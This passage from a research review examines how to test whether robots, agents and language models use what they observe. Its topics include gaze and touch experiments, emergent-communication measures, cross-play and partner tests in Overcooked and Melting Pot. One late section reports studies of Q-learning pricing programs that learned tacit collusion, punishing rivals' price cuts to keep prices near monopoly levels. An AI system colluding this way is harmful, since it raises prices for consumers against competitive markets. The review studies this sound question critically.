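| Islands: platforms surrounded by moats with narrow crossings | 5.8% | 68.4% | 86.5% | 94.9% |
| Crests: a slope in stages joined by sunken bridges | 2.5% | 79.1% | 93.8% | 98.3% |
| Pillars: a dense field of pillars with dead ends | 97.7% | 75.0% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| Bridges: two bridges, one with a hidden pit | 36.6% | 85.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% |
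| Decoys: two platforms to choose from, each with three bridges, of which one is clear | 29.9% | 62.6% | 89.5% | 95.3% |
| Average | 34.5% | 74.2% | 92.7% | 97.3% |

The robot with learned gaze beat the scripted sweeps by 18.5 points on average, far more than the averages varied between seeds. The order stayed the same when Gökbakan and colleagues used the unchanged navigation policies to steer a full simulated body that could trip and slip, with average success rates of 38%, 79%, 92% and 94%.

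On the pillars terrain, a fixed camera did almost as well as learned gaze because the obstacles stood upright in front of it. The camera also turned with the body, so the robot saw each new alley as it turned into it. Sweeping did worse because it pointed the camera away from the pillars ahead. Looking may still have a benefit that success rates don't show. In the full-body tests, the robot typically took 54 seconds to get through the pillars with the fixed camera and 33 seconds with learned gaze.

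The lead over the fixed camera overstates the value of deciding where to look. On islands and crests, the crossings lie below the view of a level camera, and the robot with learned gaze mostly pointed its camera forwards and down. A camera fixed at a downward angle would have seen some of the same crossings, but the comparison doesn't include one. The sweeping camera did look down, so it is the better baseline, although someone could probably write a better script than a regular sweep.

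### Why the camera fell idle

When the robot received complete maps, its camera drifted into a corner of its range and stayed there. The camera's images could add nothing to the maps, and no reward depended on where it pointed, so training did not favour any particular camera movement. This is good evidence that a movable camera and this training algorithm are not enough to produce useful camera movement. Such movement appears when the task requires information that the robot can get only by looking.

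But the robot with complete maps was a separate network, which had the maps from the start of its training and never learned to look. (It also trained for 400 million steps instead of 900 million, because it stopped improving sooner.) The comparison therefore shows when training produces looking, but not why the other robot made any particular glance. That robot might look down at every edge, whether or not its maps already cover the ground below.

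Another result suggests that the robot's gaze was partly routine. When it started at a tenth of the usual distance from the goal, it ran out of time in 7.7% of episodes, compared with 0.3% from the full distance. It fell about equally often from both. Gökbakan and colleagues explain that the goal marker hung at a random height, so a robot starting near it sometimes had to look steeply upwards, which it had rarely practised. This may not be the whole explanation, because the sweeping camera never tilted above level and yet did better from short distances. Either way, the robot's usual survey of the terrain failed to find a nearby goal, and in some runs the robot did not find another way of looking in time.

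### Movement that resembles a search

A robot that moves its camera a lot will sometimes find what it needs by luck. Li and colleagues call this "illusory exploration". In their croissant task, the model π0.5 turned its head at random and often failed to hold its gaze when the croissant came into view. It sometimes looked one way and reached the other. Its average search time was still 116.6 seconds, which seems respectable given that a failed search counted as 1,000 seconds. Two smaller models mostly had a strong bias, such as always turning left, and their successes often came from trials in which the croissant happened to be on that side.

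An investigator can detect such a bias by placing the croissant on each side equally often and reporting the results for each side separately. A robot that always turns left might find every croissant on the left and none on the right, a difference that an overall success rate of 50% would hide. Random turning is harder to detect from success rates, so she also needs to check whether the robot's head stops when the croissant appears.

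For touch, Schneider and colleagues trained a control agent that moved its sensor at random but learned to interpret the readings. It made as many touches as the other agents, so a difference in accuracy should come mainly from where the other agents chose to touch.

| Task | Random movement | Learned movement (two versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a circle from a square through a small moving window | 68% correct | 96% and 97% correct |
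| Identify a digit by touch | 74% correct | 87% and 89% correct |
| Estimate a digit's volume by touch | Error of 1.07 cm³ | Errors of 0.99 and 1.05 cm³ |
| Identify one of four blocks by touch | Nearly 100% correct | Nearly 100% correct |

Choosing where to touch clearly helped with the first two tasks, but barely with volume. In the task with four blocks, it made no difference to the final accuracy. Each block could produce only 1,681 different readings, so a network could memorise them all and recognise a block from a few random touches. An earlier method for learning to explore by touch was originally evaluated only on this task, so its success there was no evidence that it had learned where to touch. When Schneider and colleagues tried it on the circle and the square, it did no better than guessing.

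An agent can do much better than random movement without responding to what it finds. The digits usually extended into the middle of the platform, and the trained agents usually went there first. A fixed route through the middle might also beat random touches. Better evidence comes from a task in which the agent had to find a wrench and work out its position and angle. One version circled until it touched the handle, then slid along it, which helped it tell which way round the wrench was. Since the wrench lay in a different place each time, an agent following a fixed schedule could not have switched from circling to sliding at the right moment.

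### Paying a robot to look, and copying one that needn't

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, trained robot arms to find toys on cluttered shelves with a camera on the wrist. Unlike in LEAP, the reward depended directly on looking. It increased as the toy appeared nearer a target spot in the image and filled more of the image, with a large bonus when the toy overlapped the target. The robot therefore had a reason to look at the toy whether or not this helped it pick the toy up.

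The learned search was compared with a script that visited every hiding place in a fixed order. A third of the search score is for getting the toy into view, a third for approaching it and a third for keeping it in view.

| Task | Search score, learned / scripted | Steps to find and approach the toy, learned / scripted | Toy grasped, learned / scripted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pineapple on a bookshelf | 92.4 / 64.2 | 36.6 / 105.4 | 44.4% / 44.0% |
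| Duck on a bookshelf | 81.3 / 96.0 | 26.9 / 106.7 | 44.4% / 22.2% |
| Bookshelf and cabinet | 78.2 / 52.8 | 46.3 / 183.0 | 40.0% / 45.0% |

(The paper gives two conflicting sets of results for a fourth task, with a grasping rate of 50% in one and 20% in the other.)

The learned search was about three to four times as fast, but it led to a clearly higher grasping rate only when the robot was searching for the duck. Speed alone doesn't show what the search was responding to. A separate object detector, rather than the robot itself, also determined when the robot had seen enough. The detector checked the image every five steps, and after two detections in a row the program handed control to π0, another model, for grasping.

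Hu and colleagues also found that a robot can fail to learn to search because its teacher never needed to. In a simulated task, they trained an expert that always knew where the object was, then trained a second robot to copy it using only a wrist camera. The expert went straight to the object. The copy learned to move towards the centre of the workspace, which brought the object into view often enough for it to succeed 80% of the time. It failed when the object lay in a corner outside the camera's view. A robot trained by their own method learned to scan the workspace and succeeded 100% of the time. An investigator who knew only the copy's success rate could easily have concluded that it was searching.

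Li and colleagues avoided this problem when collecting their training examples. The people operating the robot could not see where the objects were before the episode began, and after that they could see only through the robot's camera, so they had to search too.

### An eye that works for a hand

*Eye, Robot* (Kerr, Hari and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot with an arm and a separate camera that turns like an eyeball. The researchers recorded people operating the arm while a 360-degree camera filmed the scene, so that in simulation the eye could look in any direction during a recorded movement. They trained the arm to predict the person's movement from what the eye saw, and rewarded the eye more the closer the prediction came. Before this, they had trained the eye to find objects by rewarding it for centring them, but it still learned to search over long distances when they left this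 step out.

In one task the robot put an eraser on a shelf. When the researchers moved the shelf 40 cm to the left or right after the robot picked up the eraser, the eye followed the shelf and the robot succeeded in every run. A version with only a wrist camera succeeded in 10% of runs, although it had done better than the robot with the eye when the shelf stayed still (100% against 60%). Both the gaze and the arm therefore depended on where the shelf was. This is strong evidence that the robot could track a shelf and use what it saw. It is weaker evidence that the robot would search for a shelf it had lost, because it kept the shelf in view throughout and because half of its training examples also involved someone moving the eraser, the shelf or both.

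A harder task was putting a towel in a bucket. The table groups success by what was in the eye's view at the start. Each row covers ten trials, and a towel that hung partly outside the bucket counted as half a success.

| In view at the start | Success |
|---|---|
| Towel and bucket | 80% |
| Towel only | 95% |
| Bucket only | 50% |
| Neither | 60% |

The robot did at least as badly when it could see only the bucket as when it could see neither object, which suggests that missing information was not its only difficulty. Kerr and colleagues noticed that it had trouble turning its gaze from the bucket to the towel, which it needed first. Its gaze therefore seems to have followed a familiar object rather than what it needed to know next, though with so few trials this conclusion is tentative.

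Some failures involved what Kerr and colleagues call "blind grasping", in which the robot looked left, saw no towel, and reached for an average position on the right without looking there. The robot did use what it saw, since it reached to the right when it found the left side empty. With two tubes, one look would be enough, because food that isn't in one tube must be in the other. But a towel that isn't on the left could be anywhere on the right, so a second look would have been worthwhile.

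In the tests, the program held the robot's arm still for the first two seconds to give the eye time to search, so the fact that the robot always looked before it reached is not evidence that it had learned to wait for information.

### Changing one glance

An investigator can test why a trained robot glances at something by running it more than once from a state saved just before the glance. Suppose the robot is about to turn its camera towards the two bridges. In one run, she moves the pit from the left bridge to the right one before the camera turns. If the robot uses what it sees, its route should differ from the one it takes when the pit is left in place.

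In another branch, she moves the pit after the camera has turned away. If the robot relies on what it saw, it should now choose the wrong bridge. If it chooses correctly, it must have got the information later, perhaps from another look on the way. She can prevent a second look by moving the pit only once the robot has no time for one. If the robot still chooses correctly, it may be using something she hasn't noticed, such as a difference in how the two bridges are built.

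She can also move the information without changing the answer. If she moves a sign from the left wall to the right, a robot that looks for the sign should search until it finds it and, if it can remember, turn to the right sooner on later visits. A robot with a fixed head movement will keep looking at the left wall. The moving shelf in *Eye, Robot* comes close to this test, as does a ten-minute trial in which Li and colleagues repeatedly removed or hid the croissant. Their robot scanned when the croissant was missing and held its gaze when the croissant came back into view, though they give no figures for this. They had also switched off grasping, so the trial shows that finding the croissant changed where the robot looked, but not that it changed what the robot did next. A robot that turned its head at random until a croissant was in view would behave the same way.

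Giving the robot the answer before it looks is the closest equivalent of letting an ape watch the food go into the tube. The investigator has to supply the answer in a form the robot normally receives, since an unfamiliar input may disrupt the robot instead of informing it. LEAP would suit this test because its network receives maps that represent a piece of ground the same way whatever the camera angle. The investigator could write the heights of both bridges into the maps, as if the robot had just looked, and refresh them as they faded. A robot that looks only to get this information should skip the glance and still choose the safe bridge. Gökbakan and colleagues didn't alter a trained robot's glances, so their results don't show what it would do.

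If the robot looked anyway, that alone would not establish a habit. LEAP's robot can turn its camera while walking, so an unnecessary glance often barely interferes with its task, and training puts little pressure on the robot to stop. The test is more informative when looking interferes more, for example if the robot has to stop or leave its route. The investigator can increase the interference in steps and record when the glances disappear, both with and without the answer.

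Replaying one robot's views to another, which psychologists call a yoked control, separates the effect of seeing the views from the effect of choosing them. One robot explores normally, while a second robot in an identical scene receives the first robot's views however it moves its own camera. If both choose the right bridge, the views contained enough information, and the second robot did not need to control the camera to use them. If the second robot does worse, the views may have come at the wrong time for it, or it may have had trouble using views that did not match its own movements. Feeding the views into LEAP's maps at their true positions would reduce the second problem. LEAP's scripted sweeps are a rough substitute for a yoked control, since those views also arrived regardless of what the robot needed. However, that robot had trained with the sweeps, while a yoked control would test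 a robot that had learned to choose its own views.

The recordings behind *Eye, Robot* cover every direction, so an investigator could take one moment, point the simulated eye somewhere else, and calculate how the hand's predicted movement changes. If the towel is the only useful thing to see, a view of the towel should improve the prediction more than a view of the bucket or the wall. Repeating this test for many moments would show whether the eye tends to point toward the view that helps the hand most.

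### An exam for models that have no camera to move

Multimodal language models that answer questions about images usually receive each image only once. They can't turn a camera, but they might return to different parts of the image while working out an answer. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, built a set of problems called ActiveVision to test whether they do this. Its 17 types of task, with five images each, include counting the separate regions in an aerial photograph, following a tangled rope and listing the labels along it, and counting the shapes that match a template. The researchers generated irregular shapes and positions that are hard to summarise in words, so that a model could not describe the image once and then reason from its description.

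They tested models available up to July 2026. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85 problems (10.6%) at its highest reasoning setting, while three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per problem. Seeing the images did not improve GPT-5.5's score at its lowest reasoning setting, where it solved two problems with them and two without.

The exam scores only the answers, so it does not show whether a model looked again. Someone can fail to follow a rope by guessing where it ends after one glance, or by looking repeatedly and misreading each crossing. In three path-following tasks, the models usually went wrong within the first two steps. Zhang and colleagues take the results as evidence that the models lack active observation. But such early errors suggest that the models often couldn't make out the path, and looking again might not have helped.

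Their tests of coding agents provide more behaviour to study, because these agents can write programs that process the image and then open the results. Three such agents solved 24.7%, 37.6% and 50.6% of the problems. Codex, which solved 37.6%, used its tools an average of 34 times per problem, including 18 times to view an image. These views can be observed in the agent's log, much as a camera's movements can be observed.

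In one maze problem, an agent's program mistook a shadowed hedge for a corridor and drew a route through it. The agent inspected the drawing, judged that the route never crossed a hedge, and gave the wrong answer. An investigator could run the agent again and, just before it opened the drawing, substitute one in which a thick wall plainly blocked the route. If the agent still accepted the route, its inspection would have had no effect on its answer. If it rejected the route, it could use what it saw when the evidence was clear enough, and its original error would more likely have come from misreading the image than from failing to check it.

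## Testing coordination by changing messages and partners

Part of what an agent in a team observes comes from its teammates. To test whether robot B has learned to work with robot A, an investigator can keep the doorway the same and change A's messages to B, change A's behaviour, or replace A with another robot.

### Sending a message and acting on one

Suppose A can send B one of four radio signals before they reach the doorway, and the designers gave the signals no meaning. If the robots start using them during training, researchers call this emergent communication. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, split it into two parts. In positive signalling, an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does. In positive listening, a message changes how the agent that receives it behaves. An agent with policy π and observation o is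 listening if, for some message m,

‖π(o, m) − π(o, 0)‖ > 0

Here 0 is an empty message, and the bars stand for the distance between the agent's expected paths in the two cases.

Most agents that can receive messages will meet this definition to some degree. A robot that stops for every signal and drives on only in silence is listening, even though it treats all four signals alike. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) therefore measures an agent's sensitivity, which is the number of alternative messages that would have changed its action. When this robot receives a signal, its sensitivity is one, because only silence would have made it act differently.

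When Lowe and colleagues reviewed the measures then in use, they found that most of them measured signalling. One is speaker consistency (SC), the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

SC = I(m; a)

The probabilities come from counting messages and actions over many games. SC is high if A always sends one signal before going left and another before going right. But nothing B does enters the formula, so a high SC can't show that B is listening.

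### Messages that predicted actions and changed nothing

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents to play one-round games. In the smallest game, each agent had two possible actions and four possible messages. Each agent could see a table of both agents' rewards for every combination of actions, and the numbers in it changed at random each round. The agents took turns sending a message and then acted at the same time.

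The agents' messages did predict their actions, with an SC of 0.202 (about 0.29 bits, since the paper uses natural logarithms). Random messages gave an SC of 0.001. The researchers then trained new pairs in the same way but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. An agent's messages could no longer affect its partner, yet the SC was still 0.198. The table gives SC for three sizes of game, named after the number of actions available to each agent.

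| How the agents trained | 2 × 2 | 4 × 4 | 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| With scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| With no training of the message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| With separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The link arose because a single network produced both the action and the message, and the two outputs shared all the earlier layers. To choose an action, those layers had to separate reward tables that called for different actions. The message output used the same layers, so its messages tended to differ along with the actions even when it was untrained. With separate networks, most of the link disappeared. Lowe and colleagues say that it disappeared completely, but in the 4 × 4 game the SC was still 0.124, compared with 0.008 for random messages.

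The messages also brought no measurable benefit. In the smallest game, agents earned an average of 1.43 per round with normal messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones. This makes sense because each agent could already predict the other's action from the rewards. A separate network trained to make this prediction did about as well without the message as with it. The game lacked the private information that, according to Ellis and colleagues, makes a task truly decentralised.

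### Measuring listening directly

Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication (CIC) to measure listening. For each game, the researcher calculates how likely the receiver is to take each action after each possible message, with everything else the same:

p(a, m) = π_B(a | o_B, m) × π_A(m | o_A)

She calculates the mutual information from these probabilities, does the same for many games, and averages the results. A common cause can't produce the link, just as it can't when a move is forced.

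In the smallest game, CIC was within 2% of its minimum in 89.3% of games, so the message had almost no effect on the receiver in those games. The figures for the larger games were 97.9% and 99.9%. The published minimum for the smallest game is 1.386, although the formula gives zero when a message has no effect. Since 1.386 is the natural logarithm of four, the number of messages, the published values seem to include a constant unrelated to listening. Subtracting it leaves an average CIC of about 0.03 bits. If all of that came from the remaining 10.7% of games, their average would be about 0.3 bits. The agents may therefore have listened a little in some games, but not in a way that raised their rewards.

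The researcher has to do the calculation within each game because pooling games can hide real listening. A measure called instantaneous coordination applies the SC formula to one agent's message and the other agent's action, pooled over all games. Suppose A truthfully announces whether it will go left or right. B earns more by going the same way in half of the games and the opposite way in the other half. B always makes the profitable choice, so it relies completely on the message. But in the pooled record, B goes left after half of the "left" messages and half of the "right" ones, so the measure is zero, even though it is one bit within either kind of game.

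CIC can also miss a listener's dependence on the speaker, because it weights each message by how likely the speaker is to send it in that game. Suppose a speaker sees which landmark is the goal and always sends "red" when the goal is the red one. No other message has any weight in that game, so CIC is zero however much the listener depends on the speaker. The investigator can avoid this by choosing at random among the messages that the speaker sends in other games. The test with scrambled messages doesn't have this weakness, so it provides additional evidence that the agents in the matrix games gained nothing from listening.

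Cutting the channel after training is less reliable. A network may fail just because it has never received empty messages, like the robots given black frames. Lowe and colleagues recommend training one team with the channel and another without it. If the team with the channel scores higher, its members must be using it. If both teams score the same, the team with the channel may still be communicating, since the other team could have reached that score through a convention.

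Messages may also take several steps to have an effect. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) gives a version of CIC for this case:

CIC = H(action | receiver's history) − H(action | receiver's history and messages)

An investigator can measure how much a receiver relies on messages by how much they reduce uncertainty about its action when its other observations are already known. The investigator has to train a model to predict the receiver's actions, and an inaccurate model can make the receiver seem to rely on the messages more or less than it does.

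Recent work still relies on simpler evidence. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures positive listening by how much reward rises when communication is enabled. It also shows a single hunt in which one agent finds the prey at step 9 and broadcasts a message. At step 10 another agent, which cannot see, turns round and heads for the prey. This suggests that the blind agent responded to the message, but it might have been about to turn anyway. Rerunning the hunt from step 9 with a message from a different hunt would test this.

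### Influence through actions

Agents can also inform each other by how they move. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much B's choice depends on what A has just done. If A has done a, its influence on B is

c = Σ p(b | a, s) log₂ ( p(b | a, s) / p(b | s) )

The sum runs over B's possible actions b, and s is everything else B bases its action on at that moment, including its memory. To find p(b | s), the researchers work out what B would do after each action A could have taken, then average the results, weighted by how likely A was to take each action.

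For the robot that copies A 80% of the time, the formula gives 0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits, the same as the mutual information calculated earlier. For the two robots that follow a light, it gives zero, because with the light held fixed, B's chance of going left is the same whatever A does. The method works only if A acts before B or the researcher looks at B's action one step later.

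Jaques and colleagues used influence as an extra reward in training. In one of their games, agents collect apples and have to keep a river clean. An agent with the extra reward learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so when it moved, another agent could infer that there was an apple outside its own field of view. Teams trained with this reward collected more in total than teams trained without it.

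However, influence was rare, and when agents could send messages, an agent's influence was above its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps. Instantaneous coordination was high only when the researchers restricted it to steps with at least average influence. Averaging over a whole episode could easily hide these moments. For example, if B responds perfectly to A in one step out of 25, which counts as one bit, and ignores A in the rest, the average is 0.04 bits, below the threshold that Atif and colleagues set.

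The measure doesn't distinguish help from harm, since an agent can influence another by blocking its way. Jaques and colleagues argue that this is less of a problem with messages, because the listener learns from its own reward and can ignore messages that don't help it. They found that agents that were more influenced by messages also got more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. But these correlations are across 100 training runs with different settings and random seeds, and runs that went well could have produced agents that were better at both listening and collecting apples, even if listening contributed little. And once influence is part of the reward, high influence mostly shows that the training worked, so it is weaker evidence that the agents are helping each other.

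Later versions measure effects on the world as well as on choices. Du, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much one agent's action affects another agent's next state, given the current situation. A robot can strongly affect another right in front of it, but usually not one across the room. This helps an investigator decide when to intervene, because forcing A's move while B is far away would reveal little. But B's next state also changes if A bumps into it, so the measure can be high even when B's policy doesn't respond to A.

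*Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards agents for repeatedly influencing the same parts of the environment together. In a task with two boxes, this reward made the agents move both boxes more. But they also directed influence at their own positions, where no coordination was needed, and too little at the boxes to do the task well. The added influence improved teamwork only when the researchers also specified what the agents should influence.

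### Pairing agents that have never met

An agent can respond to its usual partner and still be unable to work with anybody else. Cross-play tests this by pairing agents from separate training runs. If J(i, j) is the score when an agent from run i plays with one from run j, then

gap = average of J(i, i) − average of J(i, j) for i ≠ j

The first average is the self-play score, which agents get with the partners they trained with. In zero-shot coordination, the goal is to train agents separately so that they work well together the first time they meet.

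A small gap does not show that agents adapt to each other. Separate runs may all find the same solution if the task has only one good one. Agents trained with the same program may also share a habit, such as choosing the first action on a list when two seem equally good. Cross-play is therefore a harder test when the agents come from different programs or the task has several equally good solutions.

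A large gap is also ambiguous, and *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible causes. Training may have gone badly in some runs, the agents may have incompatible conventions, or a new partner may lead an agent into situations it has never seen, where it does something useless.

They invented a game to demonstrate the last possibility. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice presses one of several buttons, which lights up a numbered bulb, and whether the number is odd or even always reveals the animal. Bob can work out the answer whichever button she presses, so they don't need to agree on anything beforehand. Even so, agents from ten separate runs did badly when paired with each other, because each Bob had learned about only the bulbs that his own Alice lit. A Bob who trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got perfect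 scores with every partner.

The researchers then looked at Overcooked, where two cooks prepare and deliver soup. They trained ten agents in the ordinary way and ten from more varied starting points, which they collected by letting agents from different runs play together and saving every tenth state. Each agent in the second group practised from the saved states with only itself as a partner, so no two agents could develop a shared convention by training together.

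| Kitchen | Ordinary: own partner | Ordinary: new partner | Varied starts: own partner | Varied starts: new partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the failures came from unfamiliar states. This is convincing for Forced Coordination, where the gap shrank from 61 points to 8. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, scores with new partners more than doubled, but gaps of 71 and 44 points remained. The researchers suspect that Coordination Ring has two equally good strategies, so some of its remaining gap may come from conventions. The agents also practised from states that their future test partners had helped to create. Testing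 them with agents from outside the group would show whether the improvement extends to unfamiliar partners in general.

### Kitchens where conventions matter

In OvercookedV2, a new version of the game, each cook sees only part of the kitchen, and the recipe changes. In some kitchens only one cook can see the recipe, so it has to let the other know. In the two "grounded" kitchens it can do this by pressing a button that displays the recipe, which reduces the reward. The "test-time" kitchens have no such button, but both cooks find out whether a delivery was correct. In the "demo" kitchen, a cook can learn the recipe only from what its partner puts in the pot. A wrong delivery loses points, so scores can be negative.

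| Kitchen | Ordinary: own partner | Ordinary: new partner | Varied starts: own partner | Varied starts: new partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 154 | −55 | 156 | −17 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 | −12 | 165 | −16 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 | −81 | 161 | −55 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 | −30 | 137 | −12 |
| Demo, simple | 172 | 36 | 170 | 112 |

Varied starting states helped a great deal only in the demo kitchen. Recordings show that agents failed elsewhere because they relied on private signals shared with their usual partners, such as placing a particular ingredient on the middle counter, to avoid the penalty for using the button. A new partner didn't know the signal, so the pair stopped working or kept delivering the wrong dish.

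A small gap between agents' scores with their own partners and with new ones can be misleading. One method trains an agent with a population of partners, including earlier versions of them. In the simple grounded kitchen, its agents scored 64 with their own partners and 46 with new ones. This gap was much smaller than the other methods', but the agents would have scored lower than any ordinary pair that had trained together. An investigator should therefore report both scores as well as the gap.

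So failure with a new partner can come from unfamiliar states or from a convention, depending on the task. To find out which caused a particular failure, the investigator can save the state where B and the stranger got stuck, then replace the stranger with B's usual partner. If this pair also gets stuck, the state is probably the problem. If they carry on normally, something in the stranger's behaviour is more likely the cause.

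She can also test a convention by changing the signals instead of the partner. Cope and Schoots trained a teacher and a student on a game with two stages. First, both see the same objects one at a time, and the teacher sends a symbol for each. Then only the teacher sees one of the objects and sends a symbol, and the student has to name the object. The student could learn the code afresh in each episode or rely on a code fixed during training. With three objects and three symbols there are six possible codes, so a fixed code would match an unfamiliar partner's only one time in six.

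Swapping the symbols at random at the start of each episode tests whether a student learns the code during the episode or relies on a fixed one. A student that learns the code will still succeed, since each symbol keeps its new meaning until the episode ends, while a student with a fixed code will usually fail. Cope and Schoots trained agents with these swaps and found that the agents became better at communicating with partners they had not trained with.

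### Unfamiliar groups

Many tasks involve more than two agents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents over 80 tests that place trained agents in a familiar environment with other agents they did not encounter in training. The researchers train these other agents, called the background population, in advance. The score is the average reward of the tested agents alone.

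In "resident" tests, the agents under test outnumber the strangers, which shows whether a few newcomers disrupt how the group works. In "visitor" tests, the strangers outnumber the agents under test, and an agent may have to learn their customs by watching them. A third kind of test fills every place with copies of one agent to show what happens when every agent behaves the same way. For example, a robot that always gives way does well among pushier robots, but two copies of it meeting at a doorway would each wait forever for the other to go first.

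Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward often did worse with unfamiliar partners than agents trained to maximise their own reward. Good teamwork in training therefore did not reliably predict how well agents would do with new partners.

These tests deliberately put specialists at a disadvantage. Each agent in the group is drawn independently, so a football team that had learned to play with one goalkeeper might end up with three or none. A low score would show that its members can't take on roles as needed, but not that they had failed to coordinate in their original team. A high score can also mislead, because in some environments an agent joining another group might do well by collecting rewards on its own. To check for this, the investigator can compare that agent with a reference agent that cannot see the others.

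### Tests with one right answer

Average scores can also hide failures in particular situations. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed unit tests from software engineering, where programmers check small parts of a program one at a time. They put an Overcooked agent in situations where the right action is clear and checked whether the agent took it. In one test, the partner is already holding a plate and a pot still needs an onion, so the agent should fetch an onion regardless of how its partner usually plays.

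In another test from *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, the partner has stopped playing, and the agent should pick up the finished soup and deliver it without waiting for help. In a single image, a partner that has stopped for good looks the same as one that has paused for a moment, so the agent can pass only by remembering that its partner hasn't moved for some time. The test is therefore especially useful for judging whether an agent responds to its partner's behaviour over time.

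The unit tests and the average scores often led to different conclusions. Starting some training episodes from situations in games between people improved agents' results on the unit tests. But it didn't change the average score with simulated human partners for agents trained with one partner, and it lowered that score for agents trained with twenty. No agent passed more than 65% of the tests.

A failed unit test is easier to interpret than a low score, because the investigator knows what the agent should have done. But the agent may have failed to notice that its partner had stopped, or it may have noticed but not known what to do next. Adding a version in which the soup is ready and the agent is alone in the kitchen would help distinguish these explanations. The tests also cover only situations somebody thought of, as Knott and colleagues acknowledge.

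### Forcing a price cut

These partners all behave in their own way, but an investigator can also force a familiar partner to act differently than it normally would, as in the experiments with the pendulum-driven predator and with the leader and its imitator. Economists have used this method to study whether pricing programs learn to collude.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated competing firms whose prices were set by Q-learning. Each program estimated the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the prices that the firms had charged in the previous period. The researchers measured the outcome as

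Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

This measure is 0 under ordinary competition and 1 if the firms earn as much as a monopolist would. The programs typically reached 0.7 to 0.9, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they couldn't send messages.

High prices don't by themselves show that the programs had learned to collude. In economics, collusion requires that sellers have a reason not to undercut each other, usually that a rival will punish a price cut. Prices may also stay high because learning has stalled. A program that rarely tries lower prices may never learn that they would be more profitable.

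The researchers therefore waited until the programs' behaviour had stabilized, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. Its rival responded by cutting its own price, and over the next several periods both prices returned to about their earlier levels. In most cases, the firm that cut first lost more in the price war than it had gained by undercutting.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each firm normally earns 10 per period, and a firm that undercuts its rival earns 14 for one period. If the rival's response then reduces the firm's profit to 6 for three periods, the firm gains 4 and loses 12, so it does better to keep its price high. If the rival doesn't respond, the firm gains 4, and the high price would persist only because the program had failed to learn that undercutting is more profitable.

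Other economists questioned how much of this pricing is collusion. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) studied programs that gave no weight to future profits, so the threat of later punishment could not deter them from cutting prices. Prices still came close to monopoly levels when each program learned only from the price it had charged, but became competitive when the programs also worked out what other prices would have earned. *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (Abada and Lambin, 2023) likewise attributes seemingly collusive results to poor exploration rather than to sophisticated strategies.

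Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (2023). They accept that programs sometimes settle on high prices even where collusion is impossible, and argue that whether programs learn real collusion depends on how much they explore and how. Both sides therefore agree that high prices alone are not enough to show collusion. The forced price cut is better evidence because it shows how the rival responds, but the result applies only to the programs the researchers tested.

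A rival that matches a price cut may be acting on poor estimates left over from early training rather than punishing the cut, because the programs rarely see one firm charging much less than the other once they have stopped exploring. A useful control is to force a price rise of the same size. A rival that has learned to punish undercutting has no reason to start a price war after a rise, so if it cuts its price in both cases, it may be reacting to anything unusual.

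### Taking the partner away

Removing the partner midway through an episode shows whether an agent has learned something from it or only follows it. Bhoopchand and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, used this method in a simulated landscape where an agent earns reward by visiting coloured spheres in the right order. The order changes between episodes, so the agent can't learn it in advance, but it can follow a demonstrator that visits the spheres in that order.

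The researchers ran each task with the demonstrator present throughout, present for the first half only, and absent. They combined the agent's three scores into one measure of cultural transmission:

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo) / E

E is the demonstrator's own score. Subtracting A_solo removes whatever the agent could have achieved without help. The table shows the result for four imaginary agents, with their scores as fractions of E.

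| Agent | Full | Half | Solo | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the demonstrator | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Follows perfectly, then stops when left alone | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows perfectly and continues alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows less well, but continues equally well alone | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

The second and fourth agents have the same CT, although only the fourth remembers the route. To find out what an agent has retained, an investigator should therefore look at the separate scores, especially the reward it earns after the demonstrator leaves. CT also penalises agents that explore well. An agent that scores 0.5 alone can't have a CT above 0.5 unless it does better than the demonstrator.

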